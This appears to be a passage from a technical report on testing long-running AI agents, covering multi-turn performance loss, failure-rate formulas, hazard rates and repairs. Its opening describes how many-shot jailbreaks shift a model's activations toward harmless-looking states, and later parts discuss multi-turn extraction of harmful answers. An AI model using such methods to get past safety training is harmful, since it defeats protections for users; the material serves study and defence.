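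Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for an explanation in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They put 1 to 16 examples before the same harmful question. With one example, the activations lay among those that harmful questions normally produce. With 2, 4 and 8 they moved further away, and with 16 they lay among those of harmless questions. Chen and colleagues interpret the examples as a temporary form of *fine-tuning*, further training that changes a model's behaviour. Processing the examples would then shift the activations roughly as training on them would.

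The drift was observed, but the interpretation of it depends on an approximation that holds only for small changes. The formula as printed also averages over the examples, so it does not explain why the shift should grow with their number unless the size of each update grows too. As a defence, Chen and colleagues propose adding one fixed harmful question and a refusal to it after the user's message. They report that this substantially reduced successful attacks on several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not carry over to newer ones.

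Harmless patterns follow the same kind of law, so the refund agent might have a similar problem without an attacker. If it processes a queue of claims in one context, it might be more likely to approve a questionable claim after 200 approvals than after two. This is an extrapolation from the experiments, but a tester could check it by varying the number of approvals and fitting a curve.

### One instruction spread over several turns

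OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, most of which contain no series of harmful examples. On ordinary tasks, performance can fall as early as the second turn.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. For example, a school maths problem about a child making snowballs becomes a question about when he will be ready, followed by separate messages about how many he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the model under test answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so the model could try several times.

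The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and tool calls, solving maths problems, writing captions for tables, and summarising about 20 documents. Fifteen models attempted every instruction ten times in each of three formats, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The model received either the original instruction in a single message, all the pieces as a list in a single message, or the pieces over several turns.

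When the models received the pieces of an instruction together as a list, their scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original wording, so splitting the text had lost little information. When the pieces came over several turns, scores fell by 39% on average, and every model did worse on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, wrote correct database queries 97.3% of the time from the original instructions and 43.8% of the time from pieces spread over several turns. Scores for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, fell about as much as those of the other models.

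Laban and Hayashi then asked whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less consistent. Across the ten scores for each instruction, *aptitude* is the 90th percentile, roughly what the model achieves when a run goes well, and *unreliability* is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. In the multi-turn format, a good run and a bad run of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

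Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, reduces unreliability much less over several turns than it does for single messages. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on the original instructions, given in a single message, dropped from 17.8 to 2.8 points. Over several turns, it was still about 30 points with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Outputs still vary slightly at that setting, and a different word in an early reply can change everything that follows.

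In a separate experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both became much less reliable with two pieces, and spreading the instructions over more turns changed little. Performance did not fall in a translation task where each turn supplied two more sentences, presumably because the model could translate them without revising its earlier work. Several turns alone are therefore not enough to cause the loss, which seems to arise when new information should change an answer the model has already begun.

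"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" suggests that four habits may lower scores when a task's information arrives over several turns: answering before the necessary information has arrived, building on earlier wrong answers, paying too much attention to the first and last turns, and writing long replies full of assumptions. The evidence for the second habit includes an experiment that added a last message repeating all the pieces of information. That message contained everything the model would get if the pieces were given as a single list, but the context also included the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 76.6 on four of the tasks, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 with the list alone. Since the last message was complete, the remaining gap of 14.3 points must come from the earlier conversation. The 17.5-point gain from the repetition partly reflects an extra attempt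 at the answer.

Laban and Hayashi concede that their simulated conversations are not representative of real ones. Each user message adds exactly one minimal piece of information, which they call unrealistic and possibly adversarial. They still think the experiment underestimates the problem, because their simulated users never give up, misunderstand the model or leave out necessary information. But real users can also help in ways the simulated ones did not, for instance by pointing out a wrong answer, so it is hard to know whether the 39% figure is too high or too low. It is safer to treat it as a measure of how models handle information that arrives a piece at a time than as a failure rate for customer conversations.

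*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) studies models that process images as well as text, and only partly confirms the earlier findings. Laban and Hayashi had found that answers grow longer as a conversation continues. In this study, answers shrank from an average of 86 characters at the first attempt to 57 at the tenth, although even the first was several times longer than the 18 characters of a single-turn answer. Accuracy rose from 34% at the first attempt to 51% at the sixth, then fell to 26% at the tenth. Some of the fall may be due to selection, because if conversations ended at the first correct answer, as in the earlier experiment, only the hardest questions would reach a tenth attempt.

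### A formula for when a conversation turns bad

It would help testers to know in advance at what point a conversation will go wrong. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, propose a formula for this. Language models represent text as vectors, or lists of numbers, and the *dot product* of two vectors is large when they are long and point in similar directions. Let B be the average vector for desirable outputs, such as "the Earth is round", D the average vector for undesirable ones, and P₁, P₂, … the vectors for the conversation so far. The predicted number of desirable outputs before the first undesirable one is

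n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) e^(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)]

where T is a constant set by the model's design. The numerator measures how strongly the conversation so far favours desirable output. The denominator measures how far each further desirable output pushes the balance the other way, which can happen if B has a larger dot product with D than with itself. A negative numerator then means that the next output will be undesirable. If B has the larger dot product with itself, desirable output can continue indefinitely.

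Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards, in 18 combinations of model and prompt. It correctly predicted whether the change would be immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18, or in 15 of 16 after they excluded two borderline cases. A rule that always predicts an immediate change was right in 13 of the 18. The reported p-value of 0.0003 compares the formula with tossing a coin, a much weaker baseline than that rule. The formula also works less well with negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the individual words resemble the undesirable answer but the sentence does not.

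The bigger problem for testing long conversations is that 13 of the 18 cases failed immediately. A step-level test would find those failures without a formula, and the other five are too few to show that the formula can predict late failures. The version published in the journal *Patterns* covers seven models and predicted 19 of 21 cases correctly, according to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*. A follow-up, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), recalculates the prediction after each turn as the context changes.

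Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, objects that the simplified model cannot represent safety training and that the tests used only old, basic models. Johnson replies that the older models have the same mechanical design as the latest systems. That may be true of the attention mechanism, but safety training is meant to change how a model responds to harmful subjects, so the formula needs to be tested on safety-trained models. Outside testers also cannot apply the formula to most commercial assistants, because it requires their internal vectors.

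### Four possible causes

As a conversation grows, the text gets longer, the earlier turns add specific content, the model's own mistakes become part of the history, and the original instructions lie further back. An experiment can separate the effects of these changes only by varying one and keeping the others the same.

The clearest evidence that length alone changes behaviour comes from speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. These models can draw on only the most recent stretch of their input, called the attention window. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that they eventually fall silent or produce gibberish, and that this takes longer to happen when the window is larger. The models fell silent after about 1.6 window lengths. Gibberish began after about 2.7 window lengths in conversation and about 2.5 when the input was pure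 silence, so the content of the conversation cannot be the reason. The proposed explanation is that the model loses the start of the recording when the window moves past it, whereas during training every segment began afresh. If the explanation is right, a test shorter than one window would miss both faults, because the model could still draw on the start of the recording.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites work by Du and colleagues (2025) showing that longer inputs reduce text models' performance even when the added text is only blank space. Serval's own experiments separate some of the other causes. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, kept a ledger over 400 steps. At each step it received a record with a code and two numbers, and had to write a running count, the code and the sum, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. The model's own answers,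 right or wrong, stayed in its context. Serval graded the count, the sum and the recognition of duplicates separately, over 20 runs.

The count was right at all 8,000 steps, but the model's error rate in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to about 1.1% afterwards. Duplicates that had first appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to recognise late in a run. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 steps before, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. According to Serval, the experiment cannot separate the effects of elapsed steps, context length and the number of codes to remember.

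In another version, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count was wrong in all 20 runs on each of two machines, while errors in the calculation did not visibly increase. A tester who had checked only the calculation would have concluded that the extra text did no harm. The blocks did not accumulate in the history, and at step 100 the input was only about 14% longer. A list of the codes already seen also made the count wrong in every run, although it was relevant and helped the model recognise duplicates. Serval first attributed the damage to the content of the inserted text, but withdrew that explanation after a block of invented codes in the same format did about as much damage. The experiments do not show whether content, format or length is responsible.

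In many-shot jailbreaking, adding examples also adds length, so the effects of content and length are hard to separate. Johnson and Huo provide more direct evidence that the content of earlier turns matters. They changed only the order of a few questions put to GPT-2, which kept the amount and subject of the text about the same. According to Live Science, the model gave an acceptable answer to a question about whether vaccines are bad when the question came first, and a harmful answer when it came last. GPT-2 is an old model without safety training, so this shows that order can matter, but not how much it matters in current assistants.

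To isolate the effect of the model's own errors, Serval changed the count in one of the model's earlier answers, around step 100, to ten more than the true value and left everything else the same. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it, usually within one step. A reminder also worked against the irrelevant text. Without it, 15 of 20 runs went wrong. With it, none did, and when neutral text of the same length replaced it, 19 did. A single reminder after the first error was much less effective. It had no visible effect in 5 of 15 runs, and in 4 others the count recovered but later went wrong again.

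Two other experiments point to the same cause. According to *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), Huang and colleagues (2026) removed or shortened the model's own replies in multi-turn conversations, including Laban and Hayashi's maths tasks, and found that earlier replies can carry errors forward. According to Serval, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that mistakes in the history make later mistakes more likely regardless of model size, but that this stops when the model reasons before answering. Serval tested only the mode without such reasoning, on one artificial task, with a reminder that the experimenter knew to be correct. Laban and Hayashi's reasoning models did get lost, which suggests that reasoning helps a model avoid copying an old number more than it helps the model abandon a mistaken interpretation.

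The remaining possibility is that the model loses track of an instruction as the conversation continues. *DIAL* (2026), a paper about controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, tests this over ten turns. When the instruction appeared only once, in the prompt, the model followed it less and less. The DIAL method, which adjusts the model's internal state at every token, also weakened over the conversation. Its scores for turns 2 to 10 were 0.65 lower than for the same requests asked one at a time. A version of DIAL trained on longer contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while DIAL without that training scored 0.75 at turn ten. A related method had the same long-context training but stated the instruction only in the first turn. Its effect disappeared from the second turn and it scored 0.12 at the end, so the training was not enough without renewing the instruction.

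Repeating instructions can introduce errors. When Serval repeated the ledger's rules before every record, the model made a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in each of the eight runs. It made no such mistakes over the same steps without the repetition. Laban and Hayashi restated all previous pieces in every user message, which raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1 to 65.3.

A tester can apply the same approach to the refund agent with pairs of step-level tests. In both tests of a pair, a customer has failed the identity check and asks for $140, but the histories differ in one respect.

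| Difference between the two histories | Cause under test |
|---|---|
| One contains several pages of blank padding | Length |
| One contains 50 approved refunds, the other 50 refused ones | Content of earlier turns |
| In one, an earlier reply by the agent wrongly states that the check succeeded | The agent's own errors |
| One repeats the $100 limit just before the customer's last message | Instructions lost from view |

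Each pair needs many runs. Even if repeating the limit helps, the shop has to test the agent's other duties with the reminder in place, because Serval's reminders of the rules made the model worse at something it had been doing well.

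## From a failure rate per step to a failure rate per trajectory

Even if step tests measured the refund agent's failure rate per step correctly, the shop would still need a rule for converting it into a failure rate per conversation. The simplest rule assumes that every step fails with the same probability e, that the outcome of one step does not affect the others, and that a single failed step spoils the whole trajectory. A step then succeeds with probability 1 − e, and T steps all succeed with probability (1 − e)^T. The remaining trajectories contain at least one failure:

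P(at least one failure in T steps) = 1 − (1 − e)^T

If one step in 500 is wrong, 1.2% of six-step conversations would contain a wrong step. Small rates matter much more in long runs. Suppose the shop has a second agent that processes a queue of returned parcels and gets one step in 1,000 wrong. By the formula, 9.5% of its runs would contain a wrong step after 100 steps, and 63% after 1,000.

The *union bound* gives an upper limit on the failure rate per trajectory without assuming that steps fail independently. In 1,000 runs of 100 steps, the parcel agent takes 100,000 steps, and on average 100 of them are wrong. Every failed run contains at least one wrong step, so on average at most 100 of the 1,000 runs, or 10%, fail. In symbols, the limit is T · e, or e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T if the rate differs from step to step. Each of these rates must be the rate on histories that the agent reaches by itself,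 including those that follow its own earlier mistakes.

For 100 steps, the limit of 10% is close to the 9.5% from the formula. For 1,000 steps the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. To lower it to 1% for runs of that length, the shop would have to show that the agent takes at most one wrong step in 100,000, and 2,000 step tests are far too few for that. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step, a hundred times too high, would pass all 2,000 about 14% of the time.

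### The same average with different results

The average failure rate per step only loosely constrains the failure rate per trajectory. Each agent in the table runs for 1,000 steps per trajectory and fails at 0.1% of steps on average.

| How the failures are spread | Runs with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| One run in 1,000 fails at every step | 0.1% |
| One task in ten fails at 1% per step, the others never | 10% |
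| Every step fails independently with probability 0.1% | 63% |
| Every run fails at exactly one step | 100% |

The second row is probably closest to ordinary experience. For example, one parcel queue in ten might come from a supplier whose delivery notes the agent misreads. After 100 steps, 6.3% of all runs have gone wrong, compared with 9.5% under the formula. After 1,000 steps, practically every run with a queue from that supplier has gone wrong and no other run has, so longer runs would add almost no failures.

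Among runs of equal length, differences between tasks can only lower the trajectory failure rate below 1 − (1 − e)^T, because a run with several failed steps counts as only one failed run. Differences between the steps of a run raise it. In the last row, for example, the agent might make the same mistake whenever it closes a queue, so that every run fails even though the other 999 steps are perfect.

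A tester can account for differences between tasks by recording which task each step test came from, calculating a trajectory failure rate for each task, and averaging those rates. This takes many tests per task. If the 2,000 tests are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task gets 20, and a task with a 1% failure rate per step will pass all 20 about 82% of the time.

### Repeated attempts at one task

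Another way to find out how much tasks differ is to run each one several times from start to finish. *τ-bench* introduced a measure for this, *pass^k*, which is the chance that all of k separate attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. That is enough when a programmer can check several candidate programs and keep the one that works, but not for a customer-service agent, which has to get the case right every time.

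With n runs of a task and c successes, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If 6 of 8 runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass² is about 54%.

If every task had the same success rate p, pass^k would equal p^k. An agent that succeeds in half of all runs would succeed eight times in a row on 0.4% of tasks if it had a 50% chance on each task, but on 50% of tasks if it always solved half of them and never solved the rest. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) therefore recommends treating a large gap between pass^k and p^k as a warning that the runs share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task or a common prompt template.

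Real agents fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving some tasks while never solving the others. In *IDA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis under a user's guidance, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 25% of tasks in one attempt and on 5% in all three attempts. The first extreme would have given 1.6% if attempts were independent, and the second would have given 25%. Many published results cannot be compared this way. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), papers often report only the single-attempt success rate, and too often estimate it from a single run. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, is more thorough, with 20 runs for each of 507 tasks.

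For the refund agent, pass^k describes k customers who bring the same case in separate conversations. It would also describe one long run over k such cases if earlier cases didn't affect later ones, but Laban and Hayashi's experiments and the many-shot results are reasons to doubt that.

### Whether the risk changes along the way

The *hazard rate* at a step is the probability of failing there, given no earlier failure. If the hazard rates are h₁, h₂, …, a run gets through T steps without failing with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T). This product is exact even if the steps are not independent, because each factor is conditional on the run having got that far. With a constant hazard rate h, it reduces to the compounding formula, (1 − h)^T.

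A constant hazard also gives each agent a half-life, the number of steps after which half its runs have failed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write the length H at which a fraction s of runs still succeeds as

H = ln s / ln p

where p is the accuracy per step. At 99% accuracy, half of all runs survive 69 steps, and at 99.9% they survive 693. Two agents that look almost equally good in step tests can therefore differ tenfold in how long they can work.

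If the hazard fell as a run continued, the parcel agent's long runs would be safer than its first hundred steps suggest. If it rose, they would be riskier. Researchers have argued about the direction since 2025, mostly with data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave models 170 tasks that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours, and ran each model about eight times per task. They then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the time people need:

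S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

The model's *time horizon*, T₅₀, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured in minutes of human work rather than agent steps. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were four to six times shorter.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation, a constant chance of failure (hazard) per minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's curve has one adjustable parameter, compared with two for METR's, and he judged that it fitted about as well, though he had not compared them formally. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR had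 measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the METR data, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The hazard is constant if the shape κ is 1, falls if κ is smaller and rises if κ is larger. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, with most around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. Because of this result, Ord gave up his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February).

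The change matters most for short tasks and high reliability. With a constant hazard, a model's 99% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time) is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon. With κ = 0.6, it is about 1/1,160. For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, this shortens the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3. On a two-hour task, it raises the same model's success rate from 25% to 35%. Ord also pointed out that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. He slightly preferred the Weibull as more plausible, but concluded that nobody knows how long these models can work at 99% reliability.

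Zhao (November 2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the argument for a falling hazard does not work. The table of parcel runs shows why. One task in ten has a 1% chance of failing at each step and the others never fail, so the average hazard at the first step is 0.1%. As the failing runs drop out, the hazard among the surviving runs falls to 0.039% by step 101 and 0.0007% by step 501, although the risk has not changed for any task. Ord had warned in a 2025 footnote that averaging over easy and hard tasks could produce this effect.

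Zhao proves that tasks with different constant hazards can exactly reproduce METR's curve if β is at most 1, and a Weibull curve if κ is at most 1. More generally, if the hazard within each task has a Weibull shape w, a fitted curve of shape κ is compatible with every w from κ upwards. A κ of 0.6 therefore rules out w below 0.6, but is consistent with a falling, constant or rising hazard. When Zhao simulated agents with constant hazards on tasks of varied difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.532, lower than most of Hamilton's estimates for real models.

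Repeated runs can separate the possibilities. Suppose a task of length t and difficulty Z ends in success with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^w). The probability that two runs both succeed is the square of that, exp(−2Z(t/s)^w), which is also the probability of succeeding once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/w) times as long. With a constant hazard, w is 1, and succeeding twice on a half-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on an hour-long one. With a rising hazard, the second half-hour of a long task is riskier than a fresh start, so succeeding twice on the half-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a task shorter than an hour. A tester can plot the ordinary success rate and the rate at which both runs succeed (pass²) against task length, then calculate w from the horizontal distance between the curves.

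This method has its own conditions:

- Runs of the same task have to be independent once the task is fixed.
- Difficulty must have the same distribution at every task length.
- The choice of which tasks to run again must not distort that distribution.
- METR's formula has to describe the success curve.
- A half-hour task has to behave like the first half of an hour-long one.

METR's data cannot confirm any of these assumptions. Under them, Zhao found no model whose 95% confidence interval indicated a hazard that falls on average. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In that comparison, GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice at one task length as to succeed once on a task 1.23 times as long. If the hazard were constant, the longer task would be twice as long.

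The results for the newer release are less clear. The main analysis gave the same result for nine of the ten strongest models, but the comparison between batches was possible for only five, and three of them showed it. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten did. Runs that share a fault, such as a server problem, would also look like a rising hazard, and the available check for this has little power. Even if w is above 1, the reason may be that tasks that take people longer get disproportionately harder for agents, with no change in risk during a run. Zhao's main mathematical step is easy to check, and the proofs rest on classical results, but AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, which Zhao reports having checked personally.

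A shop therefore has no good reason to assume that its parcel agent becomes more reliable as a run continues. To find out, it would need to run the same task repeatedly at several lengths.

### Experiments that count steps

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a fixed task. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each message named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. They scored each addition separately, so a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct.

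All the models except the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by step 15. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be at most about 95.5% per step. The models were also near-perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. The errors came from keeping track of the total while doing both, so separate tests of looking up and adding would have missed the problem.

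To learn why accuracy fell during a run, the researchers edited the model's earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, smaller models still did worse at step 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. Earlier mistakes also lowered accuracy, which is the effect Serval cites, and the drop grew with the number of wrong answers in models of every size. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

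The hazard rate is also defined given a history without mistakes, so the experiment with corrected histories measures the hazard at step 100. For the largest models, it had hardly risen. Mistakes after the first do not make any more runs fail, but they raise the average step failure rate. A tester who puts that average from recorded runs into the compounding formula will therefore overestimate the share of runs that fail.

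In another test, researchers measured the longest list of numbers that each model could add correctly in a single reply at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the errors were independent, these results would correspond to one mistake in about 9,750, 1,940 and 540 additions. At those rates, a test of 100 single additions would usually find no mistakes by any of the three. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

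Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures on three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of these failures resembled this pattern, in which an agent keeps repeating or building on its own mistakes. They note that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is a matter of judgement.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the compounding formula on 10,664 trajectories from nine models. The models range from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters and are mostly old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of the four kinds of task, the model applied a series of operations, such as changes to account balances. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool that revealed only the next link each time. The compounding formula fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop did in 28 of the 36 combinations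 of model and task.

This does not mean that short runs predict long ones. If the formula holds, the success rate at 16 steps is the square of the rate at 8. The table compares these two values for the three models that did best on the chain task at 8 steps.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Predicted at 16 | Measured at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
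| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B had succeeded in every run at 2 and 4 steps. All the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per entry. The success rate of one weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, even rose from 13% at 8 steps to 33% at 16. For the strongest models, though, the error is dangerous because it overstates their reliability.

The share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, and Mittal concludes from this that the hazard rises within a run. These shares include steps after the first mistake, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recover from a mistake, so accuracy could fall this way even if the hazard stayed the same.

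The paper also projects success rates for longer tasks from a mean step accuracy of 0.61, but these do not follow from the formula. It gives 0.42 for 8 steps and 0.24 for 100, while 0.61^8 is about 0.02 and 0.61^100 is practically zero. This may be because the projection averages separate curves for each model and task, since a few very reliable combinations would keep such an average high. In any case, the projected figures should not be used as estimates for real agents.

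Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. The model received the same operations in three ways: one per message with the full history, one per message with a shortened history and a summary of the current state, or all in one message. Success was highest with the full history. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one. With all the operations in one message, the decline was 0.40, statistically indistinguishable from 0.44, but success started from a lower level. Mittal infers that the number of steps, not the amount of text, causes the decline.

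The comparison with the shortened history cannot establish that, because shortening also removed information the agent had produced and might have needed. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent messages in the context, their models did better. In their task, the model needs only the last total and the dictionary, and the shortened context contains fewer old mistakes to copy. Cutting the history seems to help when the remaining text contains everything the next step depends on, and to do harm otherwise.

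### When only a few steps matter

The compounding formula has also served as an argument that language models can never be reliable over long outputs. With a 1% error rate per token, only 37% of 100-token outputs would be free of errors. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that models write coherent texts of many pages and sometimes correct themselves along the way. They propose that only a small share of tokens are decisive, such as factual claims and logical connections, and that the others almost never go wrong. With n tokens, of which d are decisive, the chance of a correct output is

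P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_d)^d · (1 − e_o)^(n − d)

where e_d is the error rate for decisive tokens and e_o the much lower rate for the others. If e_o is negligible, the result depends on how d grows with length. If d grows in proportion to n, the chance of success still falls exponentially. If d grows like the logarithm of n, it falls much more slowly, and if d stops growing, it no longer falls at all.

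Arbuzov and colleagues take their evidence from other people's studies, one of which found that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured d and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and they leave agent steps to future work.

For agents, whether the argument holds depends on the job. The parcel agent decides on a refund for every parcel, so its decisive steps increase in proportion to the queue and the risk keeps compounding. An agent that spends 1,000 steps researching a single purchase might make ten decisions that matter. If each fails 1% of the time, 9.6% of runs would go wrong, and doubling the search would not change that. This is true only if the other 990 steps almost never spoil the run. If each did so once in 10,000 times, together they would add about as much risk as the ten decisions.

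If the decisive steps are few and the tester can identify them, the union bound becomes useful again for long runs. For ten decisive steps it is 10 · e_d, or 10% at a 1% failure rate, even when the run has 1,000 steps. Testing only decisive steps also exposes more failures. Of 2,000 steps drawn at random from the purchasing agent's runs, only about 20 would be decisive, and there is an 82% chance that all 20 would succeed. If all 2,000 tests were on decisive steps, the tester would expect 20 failures. Shang and colleagues did something similar when they cut recorded runs at the point where a risk appeared, but they had runs in which the risk had already arisen.

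### What repairs change

All the formulas so far treat a failed step as final. But an agent that has sent a customer the wrong delivery date can notice the mistake and send a correction. Suppose a run without an open mistake acquires one with probability e at each step, and an agent with an open mistake repairs it with probability r at each step. If x is the share of runs with an open mistake, the share after one more step is x(1 − r) + (1 − x)e. Starting from zero, after T steps this gives

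x_T = e/(e + r) · [1 − (1 − e − r)^T]

With r = 0, this reduces to the compounding formula. With repairs, the share of runs with an open mistake levels off at e/(e + r) instead of approaching 100%. For the parcel agent, with e at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, 63% of runs end with an open mistake if the agent never repairs any. The share falls to 9.1% if it repairs 1% of open mistakes at each step, and to 1% if it repairs 10%.

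The share of runs in which something went wrong at *some* point is still 63%. Which of the two numbers the shop needs depends on whether a later correction can undo the harm. A wrong date does little damage if it is corrected in time, but money refunded to a fraudster is probably gone. A grader that checks only the final state of the database, as in τ-bench, counts the mistakes that remain and misses any harm a mistake did before it was repaired.

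There is less evidence about repair rates than about failure rates. In Serval's ledger experiment, r was about zero unless the model got reminders. Mittal's agents rarely recovered either. Sinha and colleagues told their models to check the previous total before each addition. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen models with reasoning sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.

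Newer models seem to be better at repairing their errors. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by the later o1. Repeating an action that had already failed was the main problem in 12 of the GPT-4 runs and only 2 of the o1 runs, but o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. These counts come only from failed runs, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so they do not give a repair rate.

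Step tests that start from correct histories measure e but give no information about r. To measure r, the tester has to put a mistake into the history. For the refund agent, the history could show that it wrongly told a customer her identity check succeeded, and the test is whether it notices before it pays. The result depends on which mistakes the tester chooses, because the agent may notice an invented mistake more easily than one it makes itself.

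## Whether step tests use the histories the system reaches by itself

A step failure rate is an average over histories, so it depends on how often each kind of history appears in the test suite. Suppose the refund agent fails at 5% of steps that follow a failed identity check and at 0.1% of all other steps. If 4% of the tests start from a failed check, the suite gives a failure rate of 0.30%. If a new version asks for identification more often, so that 10% of its real steps follow a failed check, its real failure rate is 0.59%. A tester who knows the 10% can reweight the results to get the right rate, but only if the suite contains some failed checks.

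The *induced distribution* is how often each history occurs when the system itself produces the earlier steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses dₜ for the distribution of situations at step t after the system has taken steps 1 to t − 1. The refund agent's replies stay in its context, its tool calls change the database, and customers react to what it writes. A new version therefore has its own dₜ, even if it serves the same customers.

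### Which rates belong in the union bound

The union bound, e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T, works because every failed run contains at least one failed step. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give a version for conversations in which a user tries to extract harmful answers over several turns. If Fₜ is 1 when the model fails at step t of a run and 0 when it does not, the bound is:

P(at least one failure) ≤ E[F₁] + E[F₂] + … + E[F_T]

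Each E[Fₜ] is an average over the system's own runs, so the histories in it follow dₜ. In general, a failure rate from any other set of histories cannot replace E[Fₜ] in the sum.

Li and colleagues also prove that two models can have the same training score on a fixed set of single requests while their expected numbers of unsafe replies over T turns differ by T, the largest difference possible. By the same argument, two agents can give identical answers in every test while one of them fails throughout its real conversations, if the test suite leaves those conversations out.

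Training on single requests does limit the risk over a whole conversation under extra assumptions. Li and colleagues derive this bound:

risk of the new model ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the original model's risk, calculated on the *new* model's conversations. ρ is the share of B that lies in situations matching a training example with the same harmful intent. Training lowered the risk on those examples by a factor of at least e^Δ, and ε limits how much the risk can differ between an example and the matching real situation. L is any risk that training added elsewhere. With a tenfold reduction, ε = 0.2 and ρ = 80%, the expression in brackets is 0.32. With ρ = 30% it is 0.74. A tester can measure Δ with single requests, but B, ρ and L depend on the new model's own conversations.

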